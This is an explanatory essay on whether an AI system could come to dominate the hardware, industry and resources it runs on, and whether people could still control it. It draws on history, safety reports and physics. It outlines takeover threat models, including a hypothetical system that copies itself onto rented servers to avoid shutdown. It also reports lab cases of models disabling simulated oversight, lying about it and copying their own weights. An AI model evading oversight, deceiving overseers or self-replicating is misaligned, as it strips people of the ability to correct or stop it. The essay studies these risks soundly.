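# Could an AI System Come to Control the Physical World It Runs On, and Could People Still Control the System?

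## What the question asks and where it comes from

An AI system is software, and software needs hardware to run. A language model that answers questions, for example, may run in a data centre that draws electricity from a grid and pumps away the heat from its chips. Technicians replace failed drives and power supplies. After some years the chips need replacing too, and the new ones come from factories that depend on other factories for silicon, gases and machine tools. People do or oversee all of this work, and if they stopped, the model would stop too, however capable it was.

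The question is whether that dependence could be reversed, so that a sufficiently capable system decides what happens to the data centre, the industry that supplies it, and the land and energy that industry uses, and whether people could still overrule the system. Answers differ widely, partly because people mean different things by "power" and "control", so those terms are defined first.

### Layers, power and control

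The physical substrate of an AI system is everything it physically depends on. It has three layers, each wider than the last.

The physical world an AI system runs on can be divided into three layers. The innermost is the hardware and its power supply. A system that controlled these would decide which machines run and what runs on them, and an operator who tried to switch off one site would find that the work had moved to another. The second layer is the industry that makes and maintains the hardware, from mines and chip plants to power stations and repair crews. A system that controlled this industry would set production schedules and divide electricity between data centres and hospitals according to its own priorities, and an owner's order to stop a line would have no effect. The outermost layer is the land, air, water, minerals and sunlight that the industry uses. A system that controlled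 these would decide which valleys hold reservoirs, which plains hold solar panels and which still grow wheat.

A system dominates a layer if it can determine what happens to that layer even when people want something else. Control software already runs cooling plants all day, but it doesn't dominate them, because an engineer can override it. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Adam Bales uses "domination" differently, to mean illegitimate power over people. A system could dominate a power grid in the sense used here without giving anyone an order.

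"Power" has a broad sense in this debate, which Bales takes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. It covers anything, such as money, energy, computing hardware or influence, that helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective. This is power to do things, and Bales points out that one party can gain it without another losing it. For example, a researcher who cures a cancer may grow rich while the patients also become freer to live as they like. Gains in physical resources are more likely to come at others' expense, because easily reached deposits and good land run out. Bales also cites the sociologist Heinrich Popitz's observation that whoever plants trees or poisons a forest changes the conditions of life for generations of other people.

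Directing an environment means steering its matter and energy toward chosen ends while it keeps working. Destroying it means changing it so that it no longer supports what depended on it. A plain covered in solar panels no longer feeds the families who farmed it, but it still supports the machines that the panels power, so the same change can destroy an environment for people without destroying it for machines. Neither directing nor destroying an environment implies dominating it. A badly designed system could wreck a river basin by accident and control nothing afterwards, and a system that dominated a continent might leave its forests alone.

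### The argument as a chain

The case for expecting machine control on the scale of a planet needs seven claims to hold together:

1. Physics leaves room. Natural law permits someone to direct far more matter and energy than people direct today.
2. Intelligence finds ways to use that room. A system that reasons better than people can discover methods they have missed, and can do so without centuries of experiment.
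3. The system has reason to. Its goals, its training or its instructions favour taking control of what it runs on.
4. It can act on matter. It reaches enough actuators, meaning anything through which a decision moves matter: a robot, a valve, a machine tool, or a person following instructions.
5. It can do without people. Its hardware, power and industry keep going with no human labour.
6. Its industry grows from a few sites into something that uses a large share of the planet's resources.
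7. People cannot reverse the result.

A local loss of control requires much less than this, and no new physics, robots or growing industry. Suppose a system copies itself onto rented servers in a dozen countries and pays the rent with money it earns online. People still generate all its electricity and replace its disks, but they may be unable to find every copy, or to stop the copies without shutting down cloud services that banks and hospitals also need. For this to happen, the system needs a reason to spread (or a person who told it to) and some way to act on the world, and people must have no easy way to reverse what it has done.

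Industrial growth and the ability to do without people matter only for control on a planetary scale. Even then, a system that could get people to run existing industry on its behalf would not have to build its own, because human industry already reaches most of the planet. Bales gives two reasons why a system might seek this kind of hold over people: their labour is useful, and people at liberty might shut the system down or build a rival. He also shows that only systems in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability would benefit from ruling people. A weaker system could not overpower anyone, while one far beyond human ability would have little to gain from human work and little to fear from human anger. Even within the zone, trade may take less effort and be safer than force. A system that takes the resources people live on does not need to be in that zone, which is why much of the argument for planetary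 control depends on self-sufficiency, the ability of AI systems and their infrastructure to carry on if every human died.

### From Butler to Russell

The English writer Samuel Butler set out an early version of the argument in June 1863 in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, which he signed Cellarius. He treated machines as a new kingdom of life and argued that people were building their own successors as rulers of the earth by giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves. He predicted that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

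Butler thought machines would need human beings to feed them, mend them and bring new ones into the world. If mankind died out, they would be as badly off as people would be without animals, so he expected them to treat people kindly. He allowed that machines might one day reproduce by themselves, since machinery already helped to make machinery, but thought that day very remote. In his picture, then, machines rule while people still do all the maintenance. The letter ends with a mock-solemn call to destroy every machine at once, and the remark that if people find this impossible, their servitude has already begun. Butler is claiming that people could not reverse the machines' rule because they would rely on machines too much, even if the machines never used force.

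Alan Turing raised the prospect of machines taking control in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, and pointed to Butler's novel *Erewhon*. The reference was loose, since the machines in the novel never take control, according to a footnote in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026).

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, gave an engineer's reasons for worry in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He attacked the belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it, and that people can therefore always correct a machine they made. His counterexample was a checkers program that could beat its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction. His deeper point was that people may be able to understand a machine in principle and still understand it only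 long after it has finished its task. An off switch does not solve this, because whoever holds the switch needs to know when to use it. Wiener imagined a bottle factory set to maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He concluded that if people cannot interrupt a machine in time, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they want.

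Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. In the passage that Today in Science History reproduces, he insisted that a machine has no will. He argued that any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's own or follow from rules the programmer laid down, and that it produces nothing new unless it malfunctions. In later comments headed *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel still wrote of Wiener's "obsession with the dangers of automation", though he granted that computers were taking over many tasks once thought to belong to man.

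The two men were partly arguing about different things. The bottle factory does exactly what its owner specified, so the example stands even if Samuel's point is true. His premise also fits present systems badly, because developers now train a model instead of writing out its rules. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, an aim no programmer had specified. Samuel might have called this a malfunction, but malfunctions are what people have to worry about, and they need not be rare.

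The British statistician I. J. Good added the idea that machines might improve themselves. Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any man. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. A Gizmodo article notes that people who quote this passage often leave out that condition. They also tend to leave out the paper's opening sentence, where Good wrote that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so he did not simply oppose the project.

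Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) combined Good's intelligence explosion with instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different final goals give reasons for the same intermediate aims, such as survival and acquiring resources. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had argued an earlier version of this thesis. In Bales's summary, Bostrom envisions systems that are radically more capable than people, have goals spanning long periods and large scales, and pursue power without limit. Bales grants that the case for expecting human disempowerment is relatively strong if those assumptions hold, but he finds the existing arguments for them speculative and leans toward scepticism. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell returned to Wiener's warning about purposes and proposed machines that remain uncertain about what people want, which would give them a reason to accept correction.

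### Loss of control and the experts' disagreement

The *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, is the closest thing the field has to a joint assessment. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems are no longer under anyone's control and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible".

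The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control" instead, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps it. The difference matters for the physical substrate because people may know how to stop a system, by blacking out the grid it shares with a city, but be unable to accept the consequences. The 2026 report's wording clearly covers such a case. The Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold than either wording. Its definition, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, so a single model that resists control in one server room might meet it.

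Bengio and colleagues write that three things must coincide for loss of control to occur. AI systems must have capabilities that could undermine human control, they must have a propensity to use them that way, and people must deploy them where they have or can gain the opportunity. The opportunity depends on how critical the surrounding infrastructure is (they mention energy grids and cloud platforms), on the system's channels into the world, and on what its operators authorise it to do. The propensity could come from a person's instructions or from a flaw in training.

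The chapter's table of relevant capabilities has seven entries, including deception, persuasion, evading oversight and autonomous replication. None concerns running a mine, a power station or a chip plant. The table is not presented as complete, but the omission is consistent with the chain above, in which a system can escape control while people still supply everything it runs on. The chapter also covers only active loss of control, in which systems undermine oversight. It leaves out the passive kind, in which people come to rely on AI for decisions and gradually lose control, a process close to what other writers call gradual disempowerment. The definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* covers both kinds.

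Bengio and colleagues give no figure for likelihood. They report that some experts find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible. Others find them implausible, either because they think AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues attribute the dispute to different expectations about future capabilities, how systems will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them. The three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, also disagree. Bales notes that Yann LeCun has called the existential threat "preposterously ridiculous", while Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio take it seriously. Bengio's report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of its chair.

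In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but at levels too low to enable loss of control. In laboratory tests, models that researchers had told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. In at least one study, a model copied what it took to be its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to a new server. Models could not reliably get through steps such as the identity checks for renting cloud computers. This part of the assessment will go out of date fastest, because Bengio and colleagues also reported that the length of task agents can manage alone had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from August 2026, cites later evidence, including work on replication and resistance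 to shutdown, but still classes it as evidence about component capabilities, not a demonstration that current systems could cause a full loss of control.

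## How much matter and energy the laws of physics allow anyone to direct

The first of the seven claims in the chain, that the laws of physics would allow an AI system to control the physical world it runs on, is the easiest to check, because known physics limits how much computing a joule of energy can do and how much energy a star gives out. These limits can prove that something is impossible, but they can't prove that anything below them is achievable.

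### The least energy a computation can use

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, calculated the minimum energy needed to erase information. A bit of memory can be in either of two states. Erasing it sets it to 0 whatever it held before, so two possible states become one. But the laws that govern the memory's atoms are reversible, so two different earlier states of the atoms can't lead to exactly the same later state. As the physicist Seth Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the erased information must therefore move either to another bit or into the motion of molecules, where it counts as entropy.

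The size of the cost follows from the formula S = k ln W, where S is entropy, W is the number of states a system could be in, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Halving W lowers the memory's entropy by k ln 2. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, and at temperature T that means a heat of at least

E = kT ln 2

for each erased bit. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

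Current AI chips use far more energy than Landauer's minimum for erasing bits. NVIDIA lists a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 of its Rubin chips at a peak of 7 × 10²⁰ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or about 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. Each operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and puts out one, so it erases at least eight bits. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which the research group labels a rough note, rounds this up to ten. For ten bits, Landauer's minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, and the site uses about five million times that per operation. Real workloads rarely reach a vendor's peak figures, so the gap is usually wider in practice.

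Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that AI hardware becomes roughly 40% more energy efficient each year, which would close the gap in about 46 years if it continued. Chips built with CMOS, the standard silicon technology, would reach their efficiency limit much earlier. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) explain that a transistor needs 10 to 100 times Landauer's energy to hold its state reliably against thermal noise, and that charging the wires between transistors takes additional energy. Their central estimate of the limit is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule on 4-bit numbers, give or take a factor of five. That is about 340 times what the Rubin site achieves at the same precision, or 17 years of progress at 40% a year.

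Landauer's bound applies only to erasure, and a computer doesn't have to erase anything. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that reversible steps, whose inputs can always be worked out from their outputs, are enough for any computation. One such step, the Toffoli gate, takes three bits and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the first two. Unlike an ordinary AND gate, which outputs only that result, the Toffoli gate also keeps the first two bits.

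In practice, reversible circuits need extra lines to carry intermediate results and extra steps to undo those results afterwards. They also have to run slowly, with energy use falling roughly in proportion to speed, according to *RENESIS* (2026), which describes a design tool for such circuits. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) counts about a dozen research programmes with test chips that recover part of their switching energy. One of these chips, from the company Vaire, used around 30 percent less energy than a regular chip on the same computation, as Science News reported in *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Loss (2026), in *Classical Reversible Computation by Quantum Coherence*, proposes gates made from electron spins at 4 K that could use less than kT ln 2 per operation, but so far this is only a design. Cooling doesn't get round Landauer's bound for the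 bits that a machine does erase, because even an ideal refrigerator needs so much work to pump the heat from 4 K up to room temperature that the total comes to kT ln 2 at room temperature.

Even a reversible computer has to erase some information because of errors. When noise flips a bit, the computer has to find the error and erase the record of it, which Lloyd points out dissipates at least kT ln 2 of energy per error. The computer's minimum energy use therefore depends on its error rate and can't be calculated from the number of operations alone. The factor of five million is a fair measure of how far conventional logic is from its minimum energy use, but it isn't an upper limit on how much more efficient computers could become.

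### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

Lloyd asked the more extreme question of how much one kilogram of matter could compute if a designer put every part of it to use. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E takes at least πħ/2E to change from one state into another, fully distinguishable state, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant. Flipping a bit is a change of this kind, so the system can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second. By E = mc², a kilogram contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules of energy, which gives a limit of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Lloyd also calculated that the kilogram could store about 10³¹ bits in a volume of one litre.

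No engineer expects to get near this limit, and Lloyd wrote that there is no guarantee anyone will. To use all of its energy, the computer must turn all of its matter into radiation, and its memory would then look like a plasma at about a billion degrees. Someone would have to keep this plasma in a one-litre box and control it exactly. Cooling it would be just as hard. The box can shed information about errors only through its surface, so it could tolerate no more than about one error in every ten billion operations. Even at that rate, it would have to take in and give off 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun emits. The limit may also be too generous, since *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* derives bounds that are three to nine orders of magnitude tighter.

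Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter is more instructive: a kilogram could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second, without resembling an explosion, if each atomic nucleus stored one bit and the bits interacted through normal electromagnetic forces. Laboratory quantum computers do store bits in single atoms, but nobody knows how to make 10²⁵ atoms work together.

### From data centres to the Sun

Energy is simpler because all the quantities can be compared on one scale. The world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts.

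| Flow of energy | Average power in watts | Doublings from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres, 2025 | 5.5 × 10¹⁰ | |
| All human primary energy use | 2 × 10¹³ | 8.5 |
| Sunlight that Earth absorbs | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 12.6 |
| Total output of the Sun | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 31.6 |

The first two rows are not directly comparable, because power stations lose much of their fuel's energy before it becomes electricity, but this makes little difference on this scale. The last step is the biggest because only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light hits Earth.

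About 53 doublings separate the first row from the last. Epoch AI reports that the record power capacity of a single data centre has been doubling every ten months, and 53 doublings at that pace would take 44 years. The size of the gap alone is therefore a poor reason to think that crossing it must take many thousands of years. This calculation is not a forecast, because growth depends on the supply of power and the record for one site can grow faster than the total.

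An AI system wouldn't need any of these doublings to dominate the planet, since industry already reaches most of it using 2 × 10¹³ watts. The upper limits affect how much further the system could go.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, combine such limits into a single figure. They measure AI progress in effective compute, which counts better software as if it were more hardware, and estimate that it could rise by 23 orders of magnitude using energy captured on Earth, or 32 using all the Sun's energy. Better chips account for 6 of these, more energy for 5 or 14, and better software for 12. To get the 5, they assume that solar power multiplies the economy's energy supply by 3,000 and that AI's share of electricity grows a hundredfold. The software estimate is not derived from physical law, but from a comparison with how efficiently people learn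 and a guess at how far machines could improve on that. Davidson and colleagues add that regulation or diminishing returns may slow progress long before it reaches any of these limits.

### The Kardashev scale and the Dyson swarm

In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev classified possible civilisations by how much power they use. A Type I civilisation used about as much as humanity did at the time, Type II used the whole output of a star, and Type III that of a galaxy. Later writers usually reserve Type I for a civilisation that uses about as much power as its planet receives from its star. Carl Sagan made the scale continuous with the formula K = (log₁₀ P − 6)/10, where P is power in watts, which puts humanity at about 0.73. The scale measures only energy use, so a civilisation could move up it without becoming wiser or better at controlling its machines.

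The usual proposal for reaching Type II is a Dyson swarm, a very large number of separate solar collectors orbiting a star, named after the physicist Freeman Dyson. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out how to build one from the planet Mercury. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere the size of its orbit, comes to 3.9 kilograms per square metre, enough for a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. Thin mirrors would need much less material.

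Construction starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. They power a mine and a launcher that throws material into space, where machines turn it into solar collectors. The collectors beam energy back to Mercury, which speeds up the mining, and the cycle repeats. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight arrives as usable energy, that a tenth of this goes into lifting material, that half the material is suitable, and that making collectors and putting them into orbit takes five years. Under these assumptions, the first square kilometre yields roughly 670 more within five years, and about six such rounds would produce enough collectors to surround the Sun. In their own simulation, taking the planet apart takes 31 years, with most of the mass leaving in the last four. At its present rate of energy use, humanity would take almost three billion years to use the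 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules needed to pull Mercury apart against its own gravity.

The exact percentages barely affect the result, because growth is exponential. The result depends heavily on whether power from the collectors can keep producing more collectors. The model tracks energy and material for collectors, and assumes that mines, launchers and factories grow in step with the available power. It also assumes that no step needs people, since a workforce could not grow several hundredfold every five years.

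### Delay and heat

The speed of light is one of two physical limits that would shape such a project long before it ran out of energy. Ho and colleagues note that light travels only 16 centimetres in one clock cycle of an NVIDIA H100 chip. Light takes at least 67 milliseconds to reach the far side of the Earth along the surface, and the chip runs through more than a hundred million cycles in that time. Light takes 6.4 minutes to cross a swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun, so a question and its answer would take nearly 13 minutes.

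Each part of a computer on that scale has to act on local information and receive information from the other parts later, so "the system" would be many systems that share a plan. Together they could still control a large region, as governments in London ran colonies when a letter to India took months. But distant officials sometimes ignored their instructions, and parts of the computer could also stop following the shared plan if their aims were not exactly the same.

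The other limit is heat. Nearly all the energy that a machine uses ends up as heat, and in space the only way to lose heat without throwing away material is to radiate it. The power that an ideal surface radiates is σAT⁴, where A is its area, T its temperature and σ a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per K⁴. If a complete swarm at Mercury's distance used all the Sun's output, its outer surface would have to run at about 630 K, far too hot for ordinary silicon chips. To run at 300 K the radiating surface would need to be nearly 20 times larger, a sphere wider than the orbit of Mars, and light would take almost half an hour to cross it. Cooler computing means longer delays. (On Earth, very large amounts of fusion power would eventually warm the planet directly.)

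Heat may also make the 31-year timetable unrealistic. Armstrong and Sandberg mention the difficulty of cooling Mercury's core, but heat would probably be a problem beyond the core too. Removing most of the planet in four years takes around 10²² watts for lifting alone, and they assume that nine times as much goes into processing and losses. If one percent of that extra energy stayed on Mercury as heat, the surface would have to reach about 4,000 K to radiate it away, hotter than the boiling point of iron. Keeping the surface at 1,000 K would stretch the four years to roughly a thousand, unless the builders added radiators with a few hundred times the planet's area. A thousand years is short by astronomical standards, but it extends far beyond this century.

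### "Not forbidden" and "reachable from here"

Armstrong and Sandberg call their method exploratory engineering, which means looking for designs that fit known physics and that people could plausibly build one day. They admit that the first condition is much easier to establish than the second. To argue that people could build what physics allows, they assume that people can eventually copy anything that happens in nature, and that people can automate any task they can perform. The physicist David Deutsch goes further and argues that only a lack of knowledge prevents people from doing whatever physical law permits.

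Reversible computing shows how far engineering can lag behind what physics allows. Bennett's proof is more than fifty years old and no physical law stands in the way, yet a 30 percent energy saving on a test chip is still notable. Progress has been slow partly because ordinary chips kept improving, so few companies had reason to try anything else. A strong enough incentive or a much better designer might have sped it up, but we can't tell by how much from the physical limits alone.

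The same goes for machines that copy themselves. Armstrong and Sandberg cite a detailed 1980 design by Robert Freitas for a space probe whose self-copying part weighed 500 tons and needed 500 years to make a copy. They also cite a design for a molecular assembler lighter than a bacterium, but concede that there is no known way to build it. They chose a mass of 30 grams for their own calculations about spreading to other galaxies, partly because an acorn weighs about a gram and can grow into an oak. Living things prove that matter can copy itself, but they don't show how to build a machine that refines iron on Mercury.

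The 31 years start when a fully automated mine there begins work. Armstrong and Sandberg give no date for this, and say only that self-replicating machines and AI are plausibly available "over the next few millennia". AI has advanced a lot since they wrote this, but nobody has yet built a factory that can make a copy of itself.

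## How far intelligence can replace experiments, time and materials

No law of physics prevents anyone from building a factory that copies itself, but nobody knows how to do it yet. The second claim in the chain is that an AI system could find out much sooner than people if it reasoned better than they do. Part of the answer may already follow from facts in textbooks and databases, and a good enough thinker could work that part out without new experiments. The rest depends on experiments nobody has run, which take time, equipment and often someone else's permission.

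### Two arguments that intelligence is enough

Deutsch makes the most general claim, that only a lack of knowledge keeps people from doing whatever physical law permits. He argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that if a transformation broke no physical law but nobody could ever bring it about, whatever they knew, its impossibility would be a testable regularity in nature. That regularity would itself be a law of nature, so the transformation would break a law, which contradicts the starting assumption.

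Deutsch allows for limits on time and resources, but these apply to carrying out a transformation once someone knows how. He gives no bound on how long it takes to find out. Iron ore was in the ground throughout human history, but people learned to smelt it only in the last few thousand years. Deutsch also thinks that people can already understand anything that can be understood, given enough time and memory. On his view, an AI system could think faster and remember more than people, but it couldn't have ideas that they are in principle unable to understand. If he is right, such a system's advantage would be that it could make discoveries sooner. A lead of fifty years might be enough to control a planet, but Deutsch's argument gives no reason to expect a lead of that size.

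Bostrom and Russell make a more concrete argument by comparing people with gorillas. Gorillas are stronger than people, but their survival depends on what people decide, and the usual explanation is that people are more intelligent. They argue that if someone builds a system that surpasses people in intelligence as people surpass gorillas, human survival will depend on what that system decides.

This argument may give individual intelligence too much credit. Human brains have been about their present size for well over 100,000 years, and for most of that time people had spears and fire but no farms, cities or engines. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people owe their dominance mainly to culture, meaning skills that build up over generations and spread through large groups. He describes the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran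 out of supplies in 1861 in a part of the Australian interior where the Yandruwandha people lived well. They ate nardoo, a fern the Yandruwandha also ate, but didn't know how to prepare it safely and wasted away while eating their fill. Henrich also cites tests in which two-year-old children did no better than chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and cause, but were far better at learning by watching others.

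AI systems can have these advantages too. Engineers can copy a trained model onto thousands of machines, and each copy starts with everything the original learned, including much of what people have written down. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, add that an AI system could spend the equivalent of thousands of human lifetimes on one problem, or become expert in many fields and use ideas from one in another. A large population of AI systems could surpass people in both numbers and shared knowledge, the two advantages that may explain why people dominate gorillas.

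But copying knowledge doesn't test it. The Yandruwandha recipe presumably came from generations of people who ate nardoo, fell ill and changed the method. Henrich stresses that such recipes often work without anyone understanding why. A thousand copies of one model also share its mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. And unlike gorillas, people can anticipate a rival and discuss what to do about it.

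### What a better thinker still has to wait for

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, applies the economists' idea of marginal returns to intelligence. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Additional intelligence likewise achieves little once something else is scarce, so Amodei proposes asking what those other things are. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) reproduces the passage.

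One limit is the time that experiments take. A trial that measures five-year survival takes five years, however clever its designer. Running many experiments at once helps only if none of them depends on another's result. Suppose a project takes nine months of thinking and three months of experiments. If the thinking became instantaneous, the project would still take three months, so faster thinking could speed it up at most fourfold.

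But better thinking can also reduce the number of experiments. Say a machine has a fault with 1,024 equally likely causes. An engineer who checks the causes one at a time needs about 500 tests on average. One who designs each test to rule out half of the remaining causes needs ten. No amount of intelligence could bring the average below ten, because identifying the cause takes ten bits of information and a test with two possible outcomes provides at most one. To use fewer tests, the engineer needs an instrument that reveals more per test.

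Missing data also limits what intelligence can do. In *That Alien Message* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, imagined an extreme case in which a superintelligence watches webcam video of a falling apple and is already considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. But it could not confirm the hypothesis from the video, because Newton's and Einstein's theories predict falls so similar that no webcam could record the difference. Astronomers needed about 150 years of records of Mercury's orbit to discover that Newton's theory was slightly off.

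Intelligence can replace far more experimental work where people have already collected the data. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted more than 200 million protein structures, which MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate is in some ways equivalent to millions of researcher-years of experimental work. But AlphaFold learned from roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over five decades. Someone would first have to collect similar data in fields that lack it.

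Materials can cost far more than ideas. Only about 4 percent of the Manhattan Project's money went to Los Alamos, where physicists designed the atomic bomb. More than 80 percent went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, which produced the uranium and plutonium. Brilliant designers couldn't have replaced those plants, but better ideas later made such plants cheaper to run. Modern centrifuges enrich uranium with about a fiftieth of the electricity used by the next generation of plants, built after the war. Intelligence can therefore reduce the materials and energy a job needs, sometimes greatly, but someone still has to use the old equipment to build the new.

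Finally, people can refuse to sell land or join a clinical trial, and institutions follow their own schedules. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the US Food and Drug Administration held its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. A more intelligent applicant would have had to wait just as long unless it persuaded the officials to hurry, and people can refuse even when they can't rebut an argument. This limit differs from the others because a system could ignore a refusal if it could act without the person who refused.

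### Forecasting and steering

Chaotic systems, such as the weather, limit intelligence in a different way, because small errors in predicting them grow exponentially. Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every two days, and that the forecast becomes useless when the error passes some threshold. If new instruments made the initial error a thousand times smaller, the error would take about ten doublings (2¹⁰ is 1,024), or 20 days, to grow back to its old size. The thousandfold improvement would therefore extend the forecast by only about 20 days, and another 20 would require instruments a million times more accurate than the original ones.

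The real atmosphere is probably harder to predict than this. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small eddies double faster than errors in large storms, and then spread to the larger scales. If he was right, each improvement in the measurements would extend the forecast by less than the one before, and no forecast could reach beyond a few weeks. A superintelligent forecaster might reach that limit but couldn't exceed it.

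Controlling a system can require much less foresight than predicting it. A child can keep a broom upright on their palm by moving their hand whenever it tips, even though nobody can predict which way it will be leaning in a minute. The errors in the example above grow by a factor of about 1.4 a day, so a controller that measured the deviation daily and removed about 30 percent of it would keep it from growing, without predicting more than a day ahead. In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed that small, well-timed pushes can hold a chaotic system on a regular path. Small pushes are effective because of the same sensitivity that ruins long forecasts.

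The controller needs frequent measurements and a way to correct every kind of error that grows. A broom can fall only forwards, backwards or sideways, but errors in the atmosphere can grow in an enormous number of ways, and nobody has equipment that could correct them all. Often it is easier to stop depending on the unpredictable thing, as a grower does by heating a greenhouse instead of trying to predict the first frost.

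A system that already controlled the switches for a city's power supply would be in a similar position. It couldn't predict what the residents would do over the next year, but it could respond each day to what they had done. A system that still had to gain control would be much worse off if its plan had fifty steps, each of which depended on guessing someone's reaction correctly. Chaos and uncertainty therefore hinder a system that is trying to seize control more than one that already has it. People are also harder to steer than brooms, because they can work out what the controller is doing and change their behaviour to defeat it.

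### How much faster progress could go

Amodei estimates that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. His definition of powerful AI, which he repeats in *The Adolescence of Technology*, includes being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. He expects other factors to severely limit what intelligence can do at first, and intelligence to find ways around them later.

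Amodei's estimate of a tenfold speed-up doesn't follow from the idea of marginal returns alone, because that idea doesn't determine how large the returns are. Let I be the amount of intelligence that goes into research and P the amount of physical work, with both at 1 today. If output is 2PI/(P + I), a thousandfold increase in I almost doubles it, and no increase in I can fully double it. If output is √(PI), the same thousandfold increase raises it about 32 times. The formulas differ only in how easily thinking can replace physical work, and nobody has measured that for research with AI systems far beyond human ability. Amodei's estimate is an informed judgement, and a different formula can give a very different speed-up.

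François Chollet, who designs tests of AI ability, doubts the returns to greater intelligence for another reason. In posts quoted by the economics blog Noahpinion, he describes intelligence as a conversion ratio with an upper bound, and compares improving it to "making the ball rounder". The faulty machine with 1,024 possible causes fits this description exactly, since nobody can do better than ten tests. But Chollet doesn't think people have reached the bound, and machines could outperform people by being faster and more numerous even if they reasoned no better.

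MacAskill and Moorhouse try to calculate how much AI could speed up technological progress. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year, and they estimate that the research effort AI systems could supply has been growing about 25-fold a year. Once the two are equal, total effort would grow at closer to the AI rate. They allow for diminishing returns, since discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out and researchers who work in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. They calculate that fitting a century of technological progress into a decade would require total research effort to rise at least 600-fold in that time. In a conservative scenario, they expect AI research effort to grow ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human effort.

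They accept that slow experiments and scarce equipment would reduce the benefit, and allow for this by assuming that research effort must grow ten times more. They also give reasons why the reduction might be modest. With so much thinking available, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of research to choosing the best experiments and analysing the results. Simulations could replace some experiments, and old data might contain unnoticed discoveries. Overall progress is an average, so a century's worth of progress could occur even if medicine and high-energy physics stood still, provided that mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy fields advanced enough.

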